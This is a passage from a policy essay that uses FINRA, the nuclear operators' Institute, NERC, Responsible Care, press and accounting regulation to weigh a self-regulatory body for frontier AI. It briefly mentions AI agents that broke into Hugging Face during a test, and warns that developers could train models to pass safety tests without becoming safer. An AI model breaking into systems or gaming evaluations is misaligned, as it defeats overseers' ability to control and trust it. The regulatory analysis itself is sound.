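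The Stanford case was worse for FINRA. Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA received credible information from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent, but did not properly investigate. One obstacle was doubt about whether certificates from a foreign bank were securities, because FINRA might have no authority over them if they were not. Yet a FINRA member was selling them to the public, and FINRA could at least have pressed the SEC to act.

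In the Madoff case, the limits of FINRA's authority mattered more. His brokerage was a member and FINRA examined it regularly, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. The committee still thought examiners had come across facts they should have asked more about. It recommended better training in detecting fraud and a specialised fraud unit, and it wanted Congress to extend FINRA's authority to advisers. FINRA set up the unit, but Congress did not make that change.

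The SEC did regulate investment advisers, and it missed Madoff's fraud too. Its inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about his business since 1992. A supervising agency cannot correct a private body's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

Madoff and Stanford both benefited because regulators thought they weren't allowed to examine parts of their firms' business. An AI self-regulatory body with authority only over publicly released models would have a similar gap in its oversight, because a developer can run a dangerous model internally for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during a test, before any customer was involved.

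### Advisers who offend again

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more ordinary wrongdoing in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), using FINRA's public records to follow essentially every financial adviser registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted an adviser as having a record of misconduct if, for example, a customer had won a settlement, a regulator had penalized them, or they had lost a job over alleged wrongdoing.

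About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. Past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more offenders already and offered lower pay.

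The study shows that many offenders stayed in the business, but not how they would have behaved under a different regulator. Some of the figures may partly reflect FINRA's thorough record-keeping, since a regulator that recorded fewer complaints would have produced a lower measured rate of misconduct. But FINRA had collected and published the information that identified the riskiest advisers, and many of them kept working with customers.

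FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's count warrants some caution because its clients may benefit from criticism of brokerages, but zero is surprisingly low for an industry of this size. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

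### Too lenient or too close to government?

Critics on the left mostly complain that FINRA is too close to the industry. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a self-regulatory body could do part of the work of regulating AI but never all of it. He also worries about creating a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

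In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) favor a new expert agency instead. They compare borrowed regulation to badly patched software, which gets harder to repair with each addition. Their agency would also handle competition and data protection, so a body that covered only frontier developers would leave many of their concerns unaddressed.

Cato has almost the opposite worry, that the government supervisor will take too much control. Its commentary describes how power moved from the private bodies to the SEC after 1975, until the SEC was directly involved in regulation rather than holding its power in reserve. Cato expects the same to happen to an AI body, because courts and Congress would insist on close government supervision and full rights of appeal if a private organisation could keep a model worth billions of dollars off the market.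 This would create the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

The SEC is still taking over work from the private bodies. FINRA and the exchanges jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge database of orders and trades that regulators use to investigate the markets. On 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC proposed to take direct control of it. The SEC argued that the system was hard to administer because it had 29 owners, and its chairman said operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. The proposal fits Cato's account of power moving to the SEC, but the private owners' difficulties seem to have been a large part of the reason for it.

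Cato would split an AI FINRA into several private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, with CAISI setting minimum standards for all of them. Either the government would keep the power to impose penalties and bans, or an agency would promptly review them before they took effect. This would suit a single-purpose model, but a general-purpose model can pose both kinds of risk, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies before each release. Cato also acknowledges that developers might try to choose the most lenient body.

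Defenders of self-regulation mostly argue that government cannot do the job alone. Selig (2026), in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, said modern markets are too complex, fast-moving and interconnected for government agencies to oversee by themselves. He chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which also relies on self-regulatory bodies. InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'* reports that FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice". Both men have an interest in the system, but they may still be right about how much work it involves.

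Hoefer's defence is more conditional. He likes that members' fees, rather than yearly appropriations from Congress, would pay for testing. But in the Washington Examiner he argues that a private AI body should not make the final decision on whether a company may release a model, and that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Although he and Cato disagree about FINRA, both want private experts to do the testing and public officials to make the decisions that can shut a company out.

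Neither side has a good comparison, because nobody has observed the same brokers in the same markets under the SEC alone. The failures at Nasdaq and Stanford therefore cannot show that direct regulation would have done better.

FINRA's most recent review of itself was mainly about fairness to the firms. In 2026 it published a report by Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, and Paul Eckert, a law professor. The report has 24 recommendations, according to the National Law Review. Under these, FINRA would tell firms of possible violations when a case first went to the enforcement department, and firms could take objections to burdensome document demands to a neutral decision-maker. Many cases would have a five-year time limit, and firms would get more credit for reporting and correcting their own mistakes. FINRA has not said which recommendations it will adopt.

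Most of these proposals seem fair to a broker under investigation, but one would need care if applied to AI. It would have FINRA disclose, where appropriate, the surveillance methods and assumptions that led it to suspect a firm. An AI developer that learned exactly how a test had detected a problem in its model might train its next model to pass that test without becoming any safer.

### What carries over to AI

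Congress could copy much of FINRA's legal structure by making membership a condition of doing business, obliging members to hand over records, and letting the supervising agency punish the body itself, as the SEC did in 1996. The Maloney Act is a useful precedent for the period before membership becomes compulsory, because it put commercial pressure on firms to join. Government could put commercial pressure on AI developers too. Thomas suggests that, as an early step, it could make federal contracts conditional on following the body's standards, once CAISI had approved them.

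The number of members is a harder problem. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI body might begin with five or six. FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on the market, but expelling one of five AI developers would remove a large part of the industry, including services that other businesses and perhaps the government depended on. Members would know how reluctant the body was to do that. It would therefore have to rely mostly on smaller penalties, such as extra tests or the suspension of a single model. Hoefer adds that so few members could more easily capture the body, and he would not let them decide which companies the rules cover.

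A new AI body would also lack an experienced supervisor. The SEC was four years old when Congress passed the Maloney Act, and it has overseen self-regulatory bodies ever since. Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan reportedly named the SEC as the supervisor for AI too. Thomas grants that the SEC's experience is unmatched but doubts that it has the technical expertise, or the facilities for classified work, to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. CAISI has more of this expertise but has never regulated anyone.

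Rules for frontier AI would be less certain than FINRA's. FINRA mostly deals with misconduct that people have understood for decades, such as overcharging, lying to customers and stealing from them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, because they soon outgrow the tests and can change after certification. A financial examiner can compare the price of a bond with the market price on the same day, but an AI examiner does not yet have a comparable way to measure how much a failed safety test adds to the probability of a catastrophe.

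Outsiders would also find it harder to notice if an AI self-regulatory body was failing, because the body would have good reasons to keep some of its work confidential. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body would soon produce such findings and become a target for spies. Christie and Schultz could expose the Nasdaq dealers because they had a record of the quotes, but nobody outside the laboratories has a comparable record of how frontier models behave in internal use.

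## How did nuclear operators and electric utilities police one another?

The Nasdaq dealers had little reason to report one another because they all profited from the same breach. Nuclear operators and electric utilities have more reason to watch their neighbours. A serious accident at one reactor can turn the public and the government against all of them, and a fault on one company's power lines can cause blackouts several states away. Companies in both industries founded bodies to police themselves. The nuclear body is still voluntary in law, but the electricity body became supervised after a huge blackout in 2003.

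### Inspection by other operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that obeying government regulations did not guarantee safety, and that the industry had to set and police its own standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations opened that December. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the Institute, points out that the companies also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the US nuclear navy, as the Institute's first chief executive. According to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the civilian industry thought it could learn from the navy's extraordinary safety record.

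Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute. It described its current methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published. Dues from the Institute's 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Its roughly 305 permanent employees work alongside engineers on loan from the members for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people in 2025 for short assignments such as plant visits.

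An Institute team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 people, some from rival companies, watch the staff at work and put operating crews through simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with the Institute's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. The team assesses how far the plant falls short of the best plants, whereas the Commission's inspectors check whether it complies with the law. The team rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and explains its findings to the company's chief executive in person.

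The public never sees the ratings, but the Institute's president goes through them with the chief executives in a closed session at its annual conference. An executive whose plant has received a 5 therefore sits among competitors and colleagues who all know it. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, put attendance at the conference at 100 per cent. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on embarrassment, but its companies rated themselves, whereas nuclear executives have to answer for ratings given by someone else.

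A bad rating can also raise what an operator pays for insurance. The operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have authorised the Institute to send it their evaluation reports. If a member still doesn't respond, the Institute's head can bypass the chief executive and go to the company's board. The Institute can ultimately suspend the company's membership, but it cannot fine a member or shut down a reactor.

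### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. The fullest account of what went wrong there is a January 1988 letter from the Institute's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board. Austin, the company's chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the Commission, although Pate had criticised him in it (Austin, 1988).

The Institute's evaluators found clear signs of decline in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront staff who performed poorly, and that plant managers feared head office would overrule them if they tried. The evaluators returned ahead of schedule, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the subsequent meeting that the Institute sent a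 special letter about it.

In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The Institute had written to its members about similar errors in 1983, and then issued a fuller report. The plant's training coordinator put that report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. The Institute's investigator did not think poor training was a major factor, since the plant's courses covered the subject. The incident shows that a warning achieves little if the recipient is free to ignore it.

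By this time the NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of violations caused by operators' errors, and its senior official wrote to the company's chief executive. That autumn the NRC's chairman met him privately. The Institute inspected the plant again in October and raised its rating slightly, to a 4. But the plant still had 23 open findings, compared with 26 two years earlier, and the Institute attributed 20 incidents over the previous 22 months to weak guidance and supervision of the operators.

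Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work on the operators' shifts and make them more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep. They complained to management, which did not solve the problem, and then went to the Commission. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the Commission ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running within 36 hours. (The other was already off for refuelling.)

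The company asked the Institute for help, and Pate assembled a panel that included executives from four other utilities. Management mostly blamed the operators, but the panel and the Institute blamed head office. In September 1987 the company presented its version to the Commission. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the Commission's chairman, Lando Zech, responded with the strongest "tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard him give. Later that month the Institute put the plant back in category 5. When the Institute's staff presented another set of problems in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

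In December the company let the Institute read interviews from its internal investigation, but only after Pate insisted. Witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Others described video games, rubber-band fights and an engineer whom the operators had kept away from the controls.

In a January 1988 letter, Pate told the board that top management had received ample warning and that nobody at head office had yet been held accountable for the failure. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the Commission, all of which could put more pressure on the company than the Institute could alone. The chief executive and Austin left the company in the following months.

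The Commission proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 current and former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* dates the end of the shutdowns to 22 May 1989 for one reactor and 11 December 1989 for the other.

The Institute identified the plant's underlying management problem more than two years before the shutdown and correctly traced it to head office. But it did not find the sleeping operators, and it had raised the plant's rating a few months before they came to light. Pate's detailed chronology mentions no approach to the company's board until August 1987, when the board's committee asked for a briefing. The Commission had been almost as worried as the Institute in 1986, but it did not find the operators by inspection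 either, and it too relied on the six engineers. Once it knew operators were sleeping, it ordered the plant to shut down within a week, which the Institute had no power to do.

Pate's letter probably had more effect because the reactors were already shut down. The directors had ignored an embarrassing rating for years, but they could hardly do so once they needed the Commission's permission to restart the plant.

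### Did the Institute make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. In the early 1980s they produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power. The Institute reports that by the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents were close to record lows. The average dose of exposed workers fell by almost 40 per cent between 1996 and 2008.

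Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this the Institute achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the Institute to compare with its members. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at every plant. Later, stronger companies bought some of the weaker plants, and competition in electricity markets gave owners more financial reason to keep reactors running, so they might have improved reliability without any pressure from their peers.

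Rees considers the Institute a surprising success. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill agreed, and recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". These judgements deserve some weight because they are based on how the Institute worked, but nobody has measured its separate effect on the risk of an accident.

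The near-accident at Davis-Besse in Ohio makes it harder to defend a strong claim about the Institute's effectiveness. In 2002 workers discovered that corrosive fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel vessel around the reactor, leaving only a thin layer to hold back the cooling water. Lochbaum (2017) argues that a break could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that the Commission's inspectors drafted a shutdown order in the autumn of 2001, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the company's finances. The Institute had by then been evaluating the plant for two decades, but a second overseer adds little protection if it accepts the same assurances from the company as the first.

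### The blackout of 2003

FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility that owned Davis-Besse, was soon at the centre of a much larger failure, this time on the electric grid. Utilities had founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and it had written rules for running the high-voltage grid since 1968. Utilities followed these rules by agreement. NERC could criticise a company that broke them but could not fine it.

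On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without the operators noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's main power lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall and shut off automatically. The electricity shifted to the remaining lines and overloaded them. Shortly after four o'clock, the failure spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

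A joint American and Canadian task force found at least seven breaches of NERC's rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It did not return its system to a safe condition within 30 minutes of losing the first line, warn its neighbours, use its analysis tools to assess the danger, or train its operators adequately. The regional organisations that coordinated the grid committed the others. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties for breaking them.

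The overgrown trees were not among the seven breaches, because NERC had no clear standard for how far a company had to keep trees from its lines. Even if NERC's rules had been compulsory, they would not have covered one of the most direct causes of the blackout until someone wrote a better rule.

Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates electricity transmission between states, to certify a single body to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 binding standards took effect in June 2007. They apply to everyone who owns, operates or uses the main grid, so a utility cannot avoid them by resigning from NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write standards itself. The maximum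 penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million.

### How a grid penalty works

Suppose a utility today lets a tree grow too close to a major power line. NERC has delegated most enforcement to six regional bodies, and one of them might find the tree in an audit or hear about it from the utility. If the risk was small and the utility has already cut the tree back, the case may end without a fine. Otherwise the regional body sends the utility a notice that describes the alleged violation and proposes a penalty. The utility can contest it at a hearing, but most cases settle.

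NERC then reviews the result, so that similar breaches receive similar treatment in different regions. If it agrees, it files a notice of the penalty with FERC. The penalty can take effect on the 31st day after filing unless FERC decides to review it or the utility asks for a review. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, and the utility can then go to a federal court. FERC can also investigate and punish a breach without waiting for NERC.

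The largest penalties have followed both kinds of investigation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a joint investigation by FERC and NERC into a blackout in southern Florida. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its standards, mostly on cybersecurity. It withheld the company's name for security reasons, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

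The Duke penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, and the company took in $10 million of revenue in less than four hours. A fine of that size probably worries a large utility less than bad publicity and having to correct the faults under NERC's supervision, though publicity has little effect if the regulator keeps the company's name secret.

Power failures in Texas show another limit. Extreme cold disabled many power stations there in February 2011, and investigators from FERC and NERC urged owners to protect their equipment against freezing. NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021, cold disabled power stations again on a far larger scale. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. NERC's first compulsory standards for cold weather took effect in 2023, twelve years after the first warning. NERC could enforce its standards throughout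 that period, but until then none of them covered this danger.

### How far AI developers resemble them

Like nuclear operators, AI developers can be harmed by one another's accidents. A catastrophe traced to one developer's model would almost certainly lead to restrictions on all of the developers.

But this shared exposure is weaker for smaller failures. When the reactor at Three Mile Island melted, the utility's customers could not switch to a competitor, because most utilities had regional monopolies. An AI company whose model leaks customers' data may lose those customers to a competitor within days. Its rivals would suffer from a disaster but might profit from an ordinary scandal, so they have less reason to help it improve.

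James Ellis, a retired admiral who led the Institute, listed several such differences when he explained why other industries might struggle to copy it. Nuclear utilities competed little, used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. An engineer from one plant could therefore inspect another and use what he learned at his own, which benefited everyone. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see the trade secrets Anthropic most wanted to protect. An AI body would therefore have to rely more on permanent examiners with no ties to a competitor, and pay them what AI engineers earn.

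An AI body's small membership would be less of a problem than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Thomas expects such a body to have perhaps a dozen members, and the Institute has managed with 22. In a group of that size, every chief executive can know how every other company has performed.

American AI developers also don't need a licence to train or release a model. A nuclear operator needs the Commission's permission to run a reactor, so the Commission could enforce something like what the Institute advises. The government's interventions in AI in the summer of 2026 were too improvised to take the place of a licensing regulator. A bad rating from SAFA would be little threat if it had no predictable consequences.

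Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure, but probably not much at first. Thomas notes that even the private pool that insures nuclear plants against claims from the public offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides further insurance above that amount. He adds that cyber insurers have struggled because companies keep their data private and it soon goes out of date. An insurer of AI developers would have both problems. The developers could found a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did, but with so few members, one catastrophe could bankrupt it.

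The hardest difference to overcome may be the engineering. The Institute's evaluators can compare a reactor with dozens of similar ones that have run for decades, and a NERC auditor can measure the distance between a branch and a wire. AI examiners still have no equivalent. Google lists NERC first among the existing bodies that FARO could follow, and the legal structure would transfer easily enough. However, NERC's standards grew out of rules that utilities had already used for decades, so Congress had existing rules to make compulsory in 2005. A voluntary body such as SAFA could develop similar groundwork for AI, though the grid's rules stayed voluntary for 37 years, until a blackout led Congress to act.

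## What happened where no regulator stood behind the industry body?

The nuclear Institute operated alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Congress eventually made the grid's voluntary rules legally binding. The chemical industry, the British press and American accountants set up bodies whose rules no government agency would enforce. The press and accounting bodies collapsed in scandal. The chemical industry's programme survived, but the main studies found no evidence that it reduced its members' pollution. The American video game industry's rating system was also voluntary but worked much better.

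### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to adopt. The association wrote rules but did not interpret them, examine members' compliance or discipline members who broke them.

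Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not they belong to the association, so King and Lenox could test whether the programme worked anyway. They used reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years up to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

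When adding up each firm's emissions, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between its emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

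Members polluted more than expected for their size and products. After the programme began, their scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores, by about 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among non-members, while members continued at about their old pace.

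This doesn't prove that Responsible Care made any firm worse, because members might have differed from other firms in ways the data did not record, or might have reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself in other years, to remove any permanent differences between firms. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, of which there were few. The safest reading is that the programme did not help.

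Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used a longer record, covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their method was designed to separate the effect of joining from the effect of which firms choose to join. If firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, their slow progress is a cause of membership rather than a result.

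An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care is now cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing many such plants with similar ones whose owners faced no pressure elsewhere. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

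The result was worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled about four years of cuts.

The method's weak point is its assumption that what Dow does in New Jersey has no direct effect in Louisiana. If Dow used the same cleaner technology at both plants, membership would look better than it was, so this could not explain the increase. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, membership would look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a different kind of instrument, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so their result does not rest on this assumption alone.

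The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The two estimates are too far apart to give much confidence in either, but both suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

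One possible explanation is that an explosion does much of its harm to the company itself, while years of toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Membership may have helped firms do what was already in their interest. A voluntary AI body might similarly help developers protect their models from theft, but have less effect on dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

### What outside certification changed

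The association's critics had long complained that members assessed their own performance. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's statement that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 to compare how emissions changed at members and non-members after certification became compulsory for members. It found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A modest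 benefit could still have gone undetected.

These results cast doubt on whether outside auditors can rescue a voluntary scheme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King argues that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, but that they also need pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Certification gave Responsible Care the checks without adding much pressure. What the auditor checks probably matters too, because a company can have an orderly management system and still pollute heavily. The procedural audits in Google's plan would have the same weakness.

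### The Press Complaints Commission

British newspapers founded the Press Complaints Commission in 1991 to replace an earlier body, the Press Council. The Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press* describes how a separate industry board raised the Commission's money and a committee maintained its code of practice. The Commission heard complaints, decided whether a newspaper had broken the code, and could require it to print a ruling against it. But the Commission lacked proper powers to investigate and discipline newspapers, because it could not compel evidence or impose fines.

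Phone hacking exposed both gaps. In January 2007 a court jailed the royal editor of the *News of the World*, Clive Goodman, and a private investigator for intercepting voicemail messages. The Commission made inquiries but did not question the newspaper's former editor, Andy Coulson, because he had resigned and it had no authority over people outside the industry. In July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the hacking had gone much further than one reporter. The Commission looked into it again and said in a November report that it had found no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it. The report also criticised *The Guardian*'s coverage. The Commission withdrew it in July 2011, after *The Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler.

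By then the Commission had also lost a major publisher, Northern & Shell, which owned the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*. In January 2011 it stopped paying its share of the costs, and its newspapers fell outside the system. This showed other publishers that they could leave, which must have made it harder for the Commission to ask for stronger powers over those that stayed.

The government appointed a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the press, and he reported in November 2012. According to Inforrm (2012), a media law blog, he found that the Press Complaints Commission was a complaints body, not a regulator, and that it had given the public "a false impression of what it could do". Politicians had assumed for years that someone was regulating the newspapers. A weak AI body could do similar harm if Congress delayed legislation because it believed the problem was already being handled.

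Leveson wanted the industry to set up a new body that could investigate newspapers and fine them up to £1 million. The Leveson Inquiry's *Summary of Recommendations* says that most of the body's board members should be independent of the press, and that the board could include former editors but no serving editors or MPs. The industry and the board would agree on funding, taking into account the cost of the regulator's duties. Leveson also proposed a legal process for certifying that the body met these standards. In 2014, most of the large publishers instead founded the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which can impose fines but declined to seek official recognition.

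*The history of press inquiries* describes a cycle that has repeated every ten to fifteen years. A scandal leads to an inquiry, newspapers briefly behave better, and the old practices return once politicians lose interest. The threat of legislation did little lasting good because publishers had learned that Parliament seldom carried it out.

### How Arthur Andersen passed its review

American accountants had a more elaborate system. From 1977 the profession's trade association required firms that audited public companies to have another firm check their quality controls every three years. About 1,200 firms belonged to the scheme and audited some 17,000 companies. Five members from outside the profession sat on a Public Oversight Board that oversaw the reviews. The SEC looked at the Board's work and at some of the reviewers' papers.

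The profession had rules, committees to interpret them, and examiners, but it was weakest at discipline. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that people widely regarded the disciplinary system as ineffective. The profession could not subpoena records or witnesses, and it could not keep its investigation files confidential, which delayed cases while investors were suing the audit firm. When someone alleged a failed audit, one committee asked whether the firm's controls needed improvement but did not decide whether the firm was guilty.

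Enron, a Texas energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. The following month, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte & Touche, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had extended the review because of Enron. It examined 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) adds that Deloitte looked at the Houston office and criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, but passed the firm overall.

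Deloitte may have reported honestly what it saw. A firm can have good procedures and still give in to one valuable client, and 240 audits are a small sample of a huge firm's work. But there were signs of a wider problem. According to CFO magazine's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story, exhibits in a draft SEC report showed that the five largest firms often found major flaws in one another's audits and then gave one another high marks in public. CNN Money (2002), citing the same story, reports that the SEC's inquiry "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman. Pitt had represented all five firms as a lawyer, but the *Journal* had no specific information that he had cancelled the inquiry.

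Each large accounting firm knew that another would soon review it, so it had reason to be lenient when reviewing others. Nuclear engineers who inspect a rival's plant have the same reason to be lenient, but they work for the Institute during the inspection. The accounting profession rejected a proposal to make the Oversight Board the client for peer reviews, under which reviewers would have answered to the Board instead of the firm they were reviewing.

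The firms also controlled the Board's money. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) recounts that the SEC asked the Board for special reviews of whether the large firms were independent of their clients. In May 2000 the profession refused to pay for them. The firms later agreed to more limited reviews, but after 21 months the Board had still not managed to carry them out. In January 2002 Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the Board. Three days later the Board's members voted to disband it, and compared the decision to an auditor resigning because it can no longer do its job.

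The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes the end of Andersen, which had 85,000 employees. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002 for shredding Enron documents, a jury convicted it, and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit organisation under the SEC. The board's own staff inspect the large firms, and it can fine or bar auditors.

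The new board ended the exchange of favours between reviewers, but it still delayed publishing some criticism, giving firms at least a year to correct faults in their quality controls first. In October 2011, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011), it published its first criticism of unresolved problems at one of the four remaining large firms, Deloitte, whose quality controls gave "cause for concern". The findings came from a 2007 inspection.

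### Why game ratings worked better

The American video game industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to legislate. The ESRB gives each game an age rating, such as M for players aged 17 and over. The rating protects a child only if a shop assistant refuses the sale.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested this by sending children aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to buy M-rated games in shops.

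| Survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

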